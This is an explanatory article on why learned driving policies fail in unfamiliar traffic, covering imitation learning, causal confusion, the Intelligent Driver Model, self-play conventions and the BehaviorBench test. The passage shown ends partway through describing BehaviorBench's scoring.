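# Why learned driving policies fail in unfamiliar traffic, and what causal and counterfactual analysis shows about their dependence on other drivers

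## What is a learned driving policy, and why do other drivers make its task harder?

A driving policy is the rule an automated vehicle uses to choose its next action based on what it observes. Engineers can write this rule by hand, but a learned policy is usually a neural network whose parameters come from training on recorded driving or in a simulator. Researchers call the vehicle that the policy controls the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it.

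The observation is what the policy receives at a given moment. It may be raw camera images or a list of numbers describing the scene. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) compares driving policies in a fast simulator called PufferDrive and uses a list of numbers. Ten times a second, the policy receives 1,151 numbers: 7 about the ego vehicle, 8 about each of the 31 nearest road users and 7 about each of 128 stretches of road. It then outputs one of 91 actions, each of which combines one of 7 accelerations with one of 13 steering angles.

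### How a policy learns, and how researchers test it

The simplest way to obtain a policy is to copy a good driver. Behaviour cloning treats this as ordinary supervised prediction: given many recorded pairs of an observation *s* and the expert's action *a*, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average error small. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, write the quantity to minimise as

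L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

where π_θ is the policy, N the number of recorded pairs and ℓ a measure of error, such as the squared difference between two steering angles. Nothing in the sum depends on why the expert acted, so the policy may come to rely on something that merely accompanied the expert's braking, a fault called causal confusion.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy without an expert. The policy acts in a simulator and receives a numerical reward after each step. Training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to a larger total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. The reward reflects the designer's idea of good driving. The simplest one that Distelzweig and colleagues use has terms for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, but none for comfort or staying in lane.

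A policy that learns by trial and error needs traffic to practice in. One popular way to supply it is self-play, in which copies of the policy being trained, or earlier versions of it, drive the other cars. As *TerraZero* (2026) explains, self-play is attractive because the traffic gets better as the policy does, so training becomes harder without anyone having to design hard cases. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), self-play covers only the vehicles, while pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights repeat what they did in a recording. The drawback of self-play is that a policy can overfit to other drivers that behave just as it does.

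There are two ways to test a learned policy. An open-loop test feeds it recorded observations and measures how far its planned path is from the one the human driver took. The policy doesn't control the car, so a bad choice doesn't affect what it observes next. In a closed-loop test, the policy does control the car. If it brakes, the gap to the car behind shrinks, and its next observation includes the smaller gap.

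The difference matters when judging how a policy copes with other people. Rahmani and colleagues describe work on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings, in which very simple networks received only the ego vehicle's own state and no information about its surroundings. Their open-loop error was comparable to that of sophisticated planners with full perception. Most of the recorded driving is straight ahead, where predicting that the car will continue as before is nearly optimal. A policy that receives no information about other cars can therefore do well in such a test.

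### Other drivers are part of the environment

When the ego vehicle starts to merge into a busy lane, whether a gap opens depends on the driver alongside. The ego vehicle can measure that driver's position and speed but, as Rahmani and colleagues stress, it cannot directly observe intentions, goals or planned manoeuvres. It has to infer them from motion, context and the rules of the road.

Rahmani and colleagues put this formally by treating traffic as a game among N road users. The next state of the scene depends on the current state and on the actions of all of them, while each one chooses an action from its own, partial observation. With only two cars one can write out what the ego vehicle faces. Let *a* be its action, *b* the other driver's action and *o* what the other driver observes. Then the probability that scene *s* turns into scene *s′* is

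P_ego(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · π_other(b | o)

with the sum running over everything the other driver might do. The factor P(s′ | s, a, b) holds the physics and the road: how cars move, where the kerb is. The factor π_other is the other driver's policy. Put a different driver in the same spot and the physics stays as it was, but the left-hand side changes. If drivers in one town make room for a merging car nine times in ten, and drivers in the next town four times in ten, then the same nudge of the steering wheel on the same kind of road has different consequences. As far as the ego vehicle is concerned, it has moved to a different environment.

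Distelzweig and colleagues tested a hand-written planner, the Predictive Driver Model (PDM), in 1,000 recorded situations with a lot of interaction between vehicles, varying only the driving style of the simulated traffic. PDM reached its goal in 35.2% of the situations among aggressive drivers, but in only 17.2% among cautious ones. PDM cannot change lanes, so hesitant cars block its way. In 1,000 situations drawn at random, most of them routine, the gap was much smaller, at 70.2% against 61.5%. PDM was not trained, so it could not have grown used to one style of driver, and the roads and starting positions were the same for both styles. The drop therefore reflects how the other drivers behaved.

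A learned policy has this difficulty too, and it is also tuned to the traffic it trained in. Rahmani and colleagues point out that if that traffic consists of recordings or follows simple rules, the policy is not adapted to the interactive traffic in which it will have to drive. Open-loop scores will not reveal this mismatch, because nobody in an open-loop test reacts to anything.

### Three kinds of novelty

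Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the situations in training and those in use. For driving, it helps to distinguish between types of shift, because they have different remedies.

The most obvious kind of unfamiliar situation is a new road layout, such as a roundabout for a policy trained only on crossroads. Other drivers can also behave in new ways, as when an oncoming driver turns without waiting at a crossroads the policy trained on. Familiar elements can also appear in a new combination. A policy may have encountered delivery vans, narrow streets and oncoming buses many times each, but never a bus coming towards it just as it pulls out around a van in a narrow street.

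Experiments do not always separate the effects of unfamiliar roads from those of unfamiliar drivers. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies that trained only on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and were then tested on other maps. They performed worse than Gigaflow, an earlier and much larger self-play system. The likely causes the paper lists include relying too much on other vehicles to cooperate, so the shortfall may reflect the other drivers as well as the unfamiliar roads.

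Scenes with novel combinations are often hard as well as unfamiliar, which makes low scores on them difficult to interpret. The interPlan benchmark adds 80 hand-designed situations to nuPlan, a collection of driving recordings from four cities, and the surrounding cars still follow the same family of simple rules. Distelzweig and colleagues list scores for DiffusionPlanner, a policy that learned by imitation, of 82.8 out of 100 on a standard selection of nuPlan scenes and 25.8 on interPlan. A good part of this drop probably comes from the difficulty of the scenes rather than their unfamiliarity, because PDM, which learned nothing from examples, also fell from 92.1 to 41.7. The cleanest comparisons keep the roads and starting positions fixed and change only the drivers.

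### Log replay and the Intelligent Driver Model

Changing the other drivers requires a traffic model, which controls their vehicles in the simulation. Two old, simple models are still in everyday use, and *DriveZero* (2026) trains its main policy in traffic that mixes the two.

Log replay makes every other road user repeat its recorded movements. These movements are human, but they were recorded while the ego vehicle was behaving differently. If the policy slows down where the original driver did not, the car behind continues at its recorded speed and may hit the ego vehicle. The test is closed-loop for the ego vehicle, because the policy's actions determine its position, but other road users do not respond to it.

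The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) does respond. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2008), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, a paper whose journal version dates from 2000, designed it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It gives a car's acceleration as

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))

Here *v* is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, *s* the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which the car is approaching it. The term (v/v₀)^δ reduces the acceleration as the car nears its desired speed. The term (s*/s)² makes the car brake when the actual gap is small relative to the desired gap s*. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, a distance that grows with speed according to the headway T (in seconds), and an extra margin when the car is catching up. The maximum acceleration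 is *a*, and the comfortable braking rate is *b*.

A car is travelling at 10 m/s, and its driver wants to reach 15 m/s. The gap to the car ahead is 20 m, the minimum gap is 2 m, the headway is 1 s, the maximum acceleration is 2.5 m/s² and the comfortable braking rate is 1.6 m/s². With the exponent δ set to 4, the speed term is (10/15)⁴, or about 0.198. If the car ahead is also travelling at 10 m/s, Δv is zero, so the desired gap is 2 + 10 × 1 = 12 m and the gap term is (12/20)² = 0.36. The acceleration is then 2.5 × (1 − 0.198 − 0.36), or about +1.1 m/s², so the car speeds up.

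If the car ahead is 3 m/s slower, the catching-up margin is 10 × 3 / (2 × √(2.5 × 1.6)) = 7.5 m, and the desired gap grows to 19.5 m. The gap term becomes (19.5/20)², about 0.951. The acceleration is then about −0.37 m/s², so the car brakes gently even though the gap is still 20 m.

A few constants define the driver, so changing them gives a different driver. Distelzweig and colleagues use a minimum gap of 1 m, a headway of 1.5 s, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and a braking rate of 2 m/s². With those values, the driver accelerates at only 0.16 m/s² where the original would have pulled away briskly. Behind the slower car, it brakes at 0.97 m/s², more than twice as hard as the original.

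IDM is useful for modeling how one car follows another. Treiber and colleagues show that a car nearing a standing obstacle brakes harder than strictly necessary in an emergency and more softly than that otherwise, which keeps the model free of collisions. But the formula includes only one other car, the one in front, and has no term for a driver waiting to merge, or for distraction or impatience. Distelzweig and colleagues describe the resulting traffic as predictable, cooperative and uniform, and complain that most benchmarks use nothing else. A policy can look robust in such traffic because it is fitted to that one formula.

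### Seeing, making and imagining

Swapping one driver for another, or forcing a simulated car to brake, is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of letting its usual causes set it. The standard tool for reasoning about interventions is the structural causal model. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) presents a version with one equation for each variable. The equation computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. The noise terms have a probability distribution. The equations run only from cause to effect, so if the lead car's braking causes the follower's braking, forcing the follower to brake does not affect the lead car.

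A simple example has two cars approaching a traffic light, which is red on half of all approaches. The lead driver brakes at every red light and at one green light in five, for reasons of their own such as looking for a parking space. Half of the following drivers are car-watchers, who brake exactly when the car ahead brakes, and the other half are light-watchers, who brake exactly when the light is red.

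We can first calculate how often the follower brakes when we *see* the lead car brake. In 100 approaches, the lead car brakes 60 times, 50 at a red light and 10 at a green one. In half of those 60 cases, the follower is a car-watcher and brakes every time. In the other 30, the follower is a light-watcher and brakes only in the 25 cases when the light is red. The follower therefore brakes in 55 of the 60 cases, or 92%.

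Suppose an experimenter *makes* the lead car brake on all 100 approaches, whatever the light shows. All 50 car-watchers brake, but only 25 of the 50 light-watchers do, because the light is red half the time. The follower now brakes in 75% of cases, compared with 92% in the recordings. The recorded figure is higher because the lead car's braking was also a sign that the light was red, which it no longer is once the experimenter controls the pedal. Treating the 92% as the effect of the lead car's braking would overstate that effect.

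The remaining question looks back at a single event. Suppose the light was green, the lead car braked and the follower braked too. Would the follower have braked if the lead car had not? Kaddour and colleagues give a procedure in three steps, which they credit to the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Infer the unobserved factors from what happened (abduction). A driver who braked at a green light must be a car-watcher.
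2. Change the variable in question and leave the rest alone (action). The lead car now does not brake; the light stays green and the follower stays a car-watcher.
3. Recompute what follows (prediction). The follower does not brake.

If the light had been red, the answer would be less definite. Both types brake in that case, so we couldn't tell from the event which type was driving, and the chance that the follower would have braked anyway is 50%. Both answers differ from the average over all approaches, where 25% of followers would still brake if the lead car were always prevented from braking. An intervention describes the whole mix of drivers, while a counterfactual describes what this driver would have done on this occasion, given what we learned from the event.

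IDM can serve as one of the equations in such a model, with the driver's constants as the unobserved factors. A recording might show the car from the earlier example, travelling at 10 m/s and 20 m behind a car at the same speed, with an acceleration of +0.2 m/s². Its acceleration if the car ahead had been 3 m/s slower depends on the driver's constants. If every constant except the headway is as in the worked example, the headway must be 1.5 s, and the formula gives −1.75 m/s² for the slower car ahead. But a headway of 1 s and a low maximum acceleration of 0.45 m/s² would also have produced the recorded +0.2 m/s², and for that driver the formula gives only −0.63 m/s². Rahmani and colleagues make the same point about simulators that learn from recorded traffic, noting that passive recordings do not uniquely determine how drivers would respond to something that did not happen.

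## Why do policies that imitate human drivers fail in unfamiliar traffic?

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on situations that a human driver got into. Once the policy controls the car, a small mistake can take it somewhere the human never went, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error. The other main problem is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on the wrong cues. Other drivers affect both problems, because they react to the policy's mistakes and their movements can be among those cues.

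### How small mistakes compound

Suppose every recording shows a driver in the middle of the lane, and a policy that copies these recordings drifts 30 cm to the right. The training data has no examples that start from that position, so the policy's next steering command is partly guesswork and it may drift further. A driver alongside may respond by braking or moving over, which puts the policy in a situation that no driver in the recordings caused.

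Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a drive, and ε the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert visits. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total. For a policy π that copies an expert π*,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

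If the policy makes ten decisions a second, a ten-second drive has 100 steps. With an error rate of 0.001, the expected extra cost can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the figure would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

The square comes from mistakes that affect every later step. Suppose a policy errs one time in ten on the first step and never again on the expert's route. Its average error rate over 100 steps is 0.001. If the mistake puts the car off course for good, with a penalty of 1 per step, the expected extra penalty is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the mistakes are instead spread evenly over the drive, the expected extra penalty is still about 4.9, because a mistake halfway through spoils the other half. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that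 some problems do show this quadratic growth. In much of everyday driving, mistakes do less harm because a car that is 30 cm off centre can usually steer back.

The same paper introduces DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which collects the missing examples:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns from the recording.
2. The learned policy drives. For each situation it gets into, the expert supplies the action that the expert would have taken.
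3. The new examples join the old ones, and training on the whole collection produces the next policy.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the policy that does best in validation is the result.

For DAgger the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error in situations that the learned policies themselves got into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. With u = 1 and the same values as before (ε = 0.001 and 100 steps), the part that grows with the length of the drive is 0.1, compared with 10 for plain imitation.

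The proof assumes that the error measure is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), but a neural network's error is not strongly convex in its parameters. The result also depends on u. Ross and colleagues explain that u stays small if the expert can return to normal driving within a few steps. Otherwise u can grow as large as T, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

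Other drivers partly determine whether such a recovery is possible. If a policy pulls out too early, the mistake causes a delay of a second or two when the driver behind brakes, but when that driver doesn't brake, the cars collide and even an expert can't recover. The same policy can therefore have a higher u in less accommodating traffic. It can also have a higher ε, because DAgger collects its labels in one kind of traffic and the bound applies to the situations that traffic produces.

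### Causal confusion: when more input gives a worse policy

Compounding error is a bigger problem when the policy has learned the wrong rule. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two policies that learn from the same drives. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard hidden. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both policies predict the recorded actions well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, although braking is what turns the light on.

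In an invented example, a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes ten times for 20 frames each. The light comes on one frame after braking starts and goes off one frame after it ends. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong each time on the first frame of braking and the first frame afterward, so it gets 20 frames wrong and is 98% accurate. When the policy takes control, the light is off, so the policy never brakes and the light never comes on. Testing on more recordings would not reveal the fault, because the light and the braking go together there too.

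De Haan and colleagues produced the effect from this thought experiment in five standard tasks. These were MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop along, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two policies with the same network on the same demonstrations, but gave one of them the previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games, this was a number printed in the corner of the screen. The policy with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match the other policy or never matched it. In Pong, it was better at predicting the expert's actions in demonstrations it had not trained on, but it won fewer points.

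The real causes of an expert's actions are hard to find from recordings alone. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's current action, while the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. Training that rewards good predictions would therefore favour the previous action over one of the real causes. A standard causal discovery method measures how much information each variable adds once the previous state and action are known. By this measure, all three variables added less than 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of them causes the expert's action.

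De Haan and colleagues reprint driving results that Wang and colleagues obtained in 2019 in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's own past positions predicted unseen demonstrations better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove worse, with a distance score of 145 against 269, 2.94 interventions against 1.30, and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts are weak evidence by themselves because they vary so much (the spread was 5.72 for the policy with past positions), but that policy did worse on every driving measure.

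### Choosing between candidate causes

The remedy in the same paper treats every possible set of causes as a hypothesis. With n input variables, each of which either does or does not influence the expert, there are 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. That is 8 for the three variables in MountainCar, but over a billion for the 30 variables into which the researchers compressed each Pong image. Nobody can train a billion policies, so one network has to cover them all. For each training example, a random string G of zeros and ones switches some of the inputs off, and the network receives both the remaining inputs and the string:

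π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. After training, setting G to (1, 1, 0) gives the policy that ignores the third variable.

The last step is to choose G, which requires intervention. One option is to run the policy with a particular G for a whole episode and record its total reward. A linear regression over these episodes gives each input a weight, and the procedure then tries strings that include the inputs with high weights, so it doesn't have to try all 2ⁿ strings. The other option is to pick situations in which the candidate policies disagree most, ask an expert what to do there, and favour the strings whose policies best match the answers.

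Running the policies and asking the expert both identified the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper. Running the policies took tens of episodes. The expert had to answer only a few questions, whereas DAgger needed hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to earn similar rewards. In the Atari games, running the policies worked well but asking the expert did not, probably because agreement with an expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy plays.

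The method requires input variables that each describe one thing. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the three MountainCar variables with a fixed rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert questions. A street scene is far harder to divide into separate variables than MountainCar, and they did not test the method on driving. Trial episodes would also let some bad policies drive, so they could not be run on public roads. De Haan and colleagues object to DAgger for a similar reason: it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy gets into.

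### Why an imitating policy may stay stopped

A car's own recent motion can mislead a policy in the same way as the brake light. Drivers rarely change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next. At ten frames per second, a 30-second wait at a red light gives 300 frames, and the rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is correct in 299 of them. But a policy that follows this rule never starts moving again. Researchers call this repetition of the last action the copycat problem, and the resulting standstill the inertia problem.

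Codevilla and colleagues described the standstill in 2019 in CARLA, a widely used simulator of city driving. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) reports that Codevilla's group traced it to spurious correlations and tried to counter it by also training the network to predict the car's speed. Samsami's group then measured how often it happened to later policies. They counted a drive as an inertia failure if the car was almost motionless for at least 15 seconds before time ran out. Each policy drove 100 times in the CARLA town where the training data came from and 100 times in a different town.

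| Policy | Inertia, training town | Collisions, training town | Inertia, new town | Collisions, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Imitative Model (DIM) | 40% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| Robust Imitative Planning (RIP) | 42% | 35% | 43% | 40% |
| DIM's path at constant speed | 0% | 71% | 0% | 71% |
| Causal Imitative Model (CIM) | 6% | 14% | 7% | 31% |
| CIM without the selection of causes | 4% | 18% | 4% | 38% |

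DIM and RIP are earlier imitation methods. The inertia rate, which measures how often a car gets stuck, is of little use without the collision rate, because a car that drives at constant speed never gets stuck but crashed in 71% of the drives. In the new town, DIM got stuck less often than before but crashed far more often. CIM's inertia rate hardly changed, but its collision rate more than doubled. Both got worse at dealing with other cars, though the new town also had different roads.

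CIM controls the car's speed separately from its path. A network compresses a top-down picture of the surrounding vehicles into 128 numbers. A statistical test picks out the numbers that help predict the car's speed, and a small network uses them to predict its next speed. Only two of the 128 passed the test. One mainly tracks the positions of the cars in front and behind, and the other mainly tracks how many cars are in front.

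Most of CIM's improvement over DIM probably comes from the separate speed predictor and the way the first network divides up the scene, rather than from this selection. With all 128 numbers as input (the last row of the table), the combined failure rate was 22% in the training town and 42% in the new one, compared with 20% and 38% for the full method. These differences of two and four drives in 100 could easily be chance. The selection seemed to help more when the speed predictors were adapted to a third town with only 100 examples, where the failure rate was 29% with it and 38% without.

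The statistical test is also weaker than the word "causal" suggests. It detects Granger causality, which means that past values of one quantity improve predictions of another's future values. This identifies true causes only if the data include everything relevant. A dashboard brake light could pass the test without slowing the car, since a car whose brake light is on will probably be slower a moment later.

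### When another car stands in for the traffic light

Samsami and colleagues left traffic lights out of the speed predictor's input. They observed that in their busy towns there was usually a car in front of the ego vehicle near a light, so they expected the light itself to make little difference. A speed predictor built this way brakes at a red light because the car in front brakes. On an empty street, nothing in its input would make it brake for the light, and if the car in front runs the light, it may well follow.

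In a hypothetical example, two lanes lead up to a traffic light, and the ego vehicle is waiting in the left one. In the training town, both lanes get a green light together, and the driver in the right lane sets off promptly in 95 cases out of 100. A car moving alongside is much easier to detect than a few coloured pixels in the distance, so the policy learns to go when the neighbouring car goes. This works 95% of the time on the recordings. In a second town, the right lane has its own green arrow, which comes on early in three cases out of ten, and in those cases the policy drives into the junction on red. In a third town, drivers look at their phones and set off late. The policy waits with them, which an observer could mistake for ordinary inertia.

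DAgger can correct a policy's reliance on the brake light. If the policy fails to brake, the expert labels that image "brake" even though the dashboard light is off, and the next round of training includes it. DAgger cannot correct a reliance on the neighbouring car in the same way, because the neighbours in the training town set off when the light turns green however the policy drives. Almost every new label is therefore consistent with following either the light or the neighbour. To separate the two, someone has to find traffic in which the neighbour's start and the green light do not coincide, or create it in a simulator by making the neighbour set off on red.

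### Remedies for the car's own history

ChauffeurNet, a system that Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale published in 2019, introduced two remedies that are still in use. The first, input dropout, sometimes hides the ego vehicle's past positions at random during training, so that the policy learns to drive without them. The second is training on synthesised errors, which are recorded drives altered to put the car in a bad position, so that the policy learns to recover. This gives some of the benefit of DAgger without having to query an expert.

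De Haan and colleagues found that dropout helped in MountainCar and Hopper, though clearly less than their own method of finding the right causes. It helped in only one of the three Atari games. They explain that dropout amounts to using all the candidate policies at once, including those that rely on the wrong inputs.

Neither hiding the ego vehicle's past positions nor the speed prediction that Codevilla's group added stops a policy from relying on cues from a neighbouring car. Synthesised errors help a little more because they place the ego vehicle in unfamiliar positions among other cars. But those cars still move as they did in the recording, so the policy doesn't learn how a driver responds when the ego vehicle cuts in.

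### Remedies that extend to other road users

Dropout can also hide whole objects. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called OREO. A network first learns to assign each image patch one of 512 codes, and patches that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same code. While the policy trains, each code has a 50% chance of being switched off, which hides all the patches that share it. Ordinary dropout removes scattered pieces, which usually leaves enough of an object to recognise it.

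Across 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, OREO averaged 105.6% of the human score, compared with 73.2% for behaviour cloning and 79.0% for ordinary dropout. In the racing game Enduro, the closest of these to traffic, OREO raised the score from 241 to 523. Its network responded to approaching cars, while the behaviour-cloning network responded mainly to the area around its own car and to the scoreboard.

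Park and colleagues also trained policies on 150 demonstrations from CARLA. With OREO, the share of successful drives rose from 75% to 87% on straight routes, from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn, and from 18% to 30% on routes with other moving road users. Ordinary dropout reached 26% on the routes with other road users, and results varied by about five points between training runs, so OREO's lead over dropout is too small to count as evidence that it handles traffic better.

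OREO discourages the policy from depending on any single object, but it has no information about which objects matter. At the two-lane traffic light, it would sometimes hide the light and sometimes the neighbouring car. The policy would probably learn to use both, which is an improvement but leaves it partly dependent on that car.

A human driver's eyes can supply the missing information. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked while they drove in CARLA. From this they made a mask for each image, which is bright where the driver was looking and fainter where the driver looked shortly before or after. Training then minimises

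L = L_BC + λ · L_gaze

where L_BC is the ordinary imitation error, L_gaze is the squared difference between the mask and a map of where the network is most active, and λ sets the balance between them. The policy needs no eye tracker once it has been trained.

Trained on 71 minutes of driving, GABRIL improved on behaviour cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training set and by 8.5% on unseen routes, more than any other method compared. The unseen routes differed in weather and lighting, but the researchers did not vary how other drivers behaved, so the result does not show whether the policy would cope with unfamiliar behaviour. In one example, the trained network responded to an oncoming bicycle and to cars in the opposite lane before a left turn, so the method does extend to other road users. But gaze shows only where a driver looked. A driver waiting at the two-lane light may well glance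 at the neighbouring car, and the mask would then strengthen the policy's reliance on that car. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also state that they did not design GABRIL for the copycat problem.

Of the methods in this section, the one that most directly trains a policy to deal with other road users is perception-guided self-supervision. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, start from a network that detects lanes and vehicles in camera images, predicts where the vehicles will go and plans a path. They use its detections and predictions as additional training targets for the plan:

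- The policy has to choose the lane in which the expert ended up.
- Where a lane's centre line is close to the expert's path, the policy learns to follow the centre line.
- The policy incurs a penalty if its planned path overlaps with the predicted path of another road user.

The penalty is the sum of max(0, β − d) over all moments with a predicted overlap, where d is the distance between the two vehicles' positions and β is a chosen threshold. If β is 5 m and the positions are 2 m apart at one of these moments, that moment adds 3 to the penalty.

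Huang and colleagues tested the resulting policy on Bench2Drive, 220 CARLA routes that cover 44 kinds of difficult situation. A drive succeeds only if the car arrives without a collision or a traffic offence. The policy succeeded on 48.64% of the routes, compared with 15.00% for VAD-Base, an imitation policy with a similar network. Its ride was much less comfortable than VAD-Base's, with a comfort score of 12.37 against 46.01.

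They also added the training targets one at a time and measured success in merging and overtaking. The policy trained by imitation alone succeeded in 16% of merging situations and 13% of overtaking situations. Adding both lane targets raised these rates to 24% and 44%, and then adding the penalty for predicted overlaps raised them to 35% and 73%. The penalty without the lane targets gave 25% for merging but only 7% for overtaking, probably because the policy became too cautious to pass an obstacle. Training a policy to avoid other cars is evidently of limited use unless it also learns where else it could drive.

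Another version, which dropped the imitation error altogether, shows clearly that open-loop scores can mislead. Its average open-loop error more than tripled, from 0.87 to 2.89, yet its average success rate in merging and overtaking was 33%, compared with 15% for pure imitation.

Huang and colleagues attribute these gains to reduced causal confusion. They argue that the expert's path contributes to the problem as well as the policy's inputs, since people wander within their lane for reasons that no camera records. This stretches the term, because random wandering makes the targets noisy but does not give the policy a false cause to rely on, such as the brake light. Following the centre line may help simply because it is a better target. The designers wrote the penalty for overlaps as a rule, so the policy did not have to discover why the expert kept clear of other cars.

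The penalty also depends on how accurately the network predicts the movements of other vehicles. It learns to make these predictions in the same CARLA traffic in which it learns to drive, and the test routes cover the same kinds of situations as the training data. If other drivers behaved differently, both the predictions and the plan could be wrong.

### Where imitation stands in 2026

Even in the strongest of these closed-loop results, published in late 2025, the policy fails on about half of the Bench2Drive routes. DiffusionPlanner's low interPlan score, which Distelzweig and colleagues list in 2026, is weaker evidence of the same limit, because the interPlan scenes are hard as well as unfamiliar. As of 2026, imitation is a good way to obtain a policy for common situations, but there is little evidence that any of the remedies makes such a policy reliable among drivers who behave differently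 from those in its recordings. Projects such as *TerraZero* and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* use reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the consequences of its own mistakes in simulated traffic.

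## Why do policies trained by reinforcement learning fail against drivers they did not train with?

Reinforcement learning lets a policy learn from its own mistakes, but in self-play it makes those mistakes only while driving among copies of itself. It can therefore learn to drive almost perfectly with those copies and still drive poorly around anyone else.

In self-play, the other driver's policy is a copy of π, the policy in training. Let J(π, σ) be the average total reward of a policy π in traffic that σ controls. Self-play trains π to increase J(π, π). A car on the road needs a high J(π, σ) for drivers σ who learned elsewhere, and self-play never measures this.

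### Two conventions for one narrow street

Two cars arrive at the same moment at opposite ends of a sloping street where parked cars leave room for only one vehicle at a time. Each driver can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the one who goes receives a reward of 2 and the one who waits receives 1. If both wait, both receive 0. If both go, they crash and receive −10 each.

"Uphill goes first" and "downhill goes first" are equally good conventions. Under either, one car goes and the other waits at every meeting, and the average reward is 1.5.

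Chance decides which of the two rules self-play produces. If the other driver goes with probability q, a driver can expect 2(1 − q) − 10q = 2 − 12q from going and q from waiting, so going is better only if q is below 2/13, or about 15%. At the start of training, everyone acts at random and q is 50%, so all drivers learn to wait more often. Random variation might later leave uphill drivers going 20% of the time and downhill drivers 10%. An uphill driver then expects 0.8 from going and 0.1 from waiting, while a downhill driver expects −0.4 from going and 0.2 from waiting. Uphill drivers therefore go more often and downhill drivers less often, which widens the difference until the uphill car always goes and the downhill car always waits. If the random variation had favoured the downhill drivers, training would have produced the opposite rule.

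A car from an uphill-first population now drives in a downhill-first town. When it is driving uphill, both cars go and crash, and when it is driving downhill, both cars wait. If each case occurs half the time, the car's average reward is −5, compared with 1.5 in its own population, even though every driver coordinates perfectly with others from its own population.

More self-play doesn't prepare a policy for drivers who follow a different convention. If the policy trains only with copies that let the uphill car go first, it never meets an uphill driver who waits, so it has no chance to learn how to respond. It could handle either convention by slowing down to see whether the other car slows too. But slowing down takes time and brings no benefit when every car follows the same convention, so self-play trains the policy not to do it.

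A policy can also depend on its copies without any rule about who goes first. If two cars need an extra metre between them to pass safely, two copies can each move over by half a metre and pass. A copy that moves over by the same half metre will be too close to pass safely if the other driver does not move over.

### What BehaviorBench measured

In May 2026, Distelzweig and colleagues published BehaviorBench, a test for this kind of dependence. Its scenes start from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recorded traffic from six US cities. One set, Random1k, has 1,000 scenes drawn at random. The other, Interactive1k, has the 1,000 scenes with the highest interactivity scores. The score depends most on how many other road users' recorded paths cross the ego vehicle's path, and next on how long the ego vehicle was less than three seconds from a collision. It drops by half if the ego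 vehicle needs neither a turn nor a lane change.

In each scene, the policy under test drives one car, and one of eight traffic settings supplies the other vehicles:

- IDM
- log replay
- SMART, a model that learned from Waymo recordings to predict how all the vehicles in a scene will move, half a second at a time
- copies of a policy trained by self-play
- aggressive, normal or cautious drivers, which are three styles of a single network that also learned by self-play
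- a mixture of those three styles.

The score for one scene is

Score = (1 − C) · (1 − R) · G · (0.2·S_comfort + 0.5·S_align + 0.3·S_centre)

C is 1 if the ego vehicle causes a collision, R is 1 if it leaves the road, and G is 1 if it reaches its goal. Otherwise each is 0. The three S terms range from 0 to 1 and measure how smoothly the car drives, how often it points along its lane and how close it stays to the lane's centre. A car that arrives safely with values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.24 = 0.79, or 79 on the 100-point scale used in the results. It scores 0 if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to arrive. A car that someone else hits also scores 0, because any collision ends the drive before the car reaches its goal.

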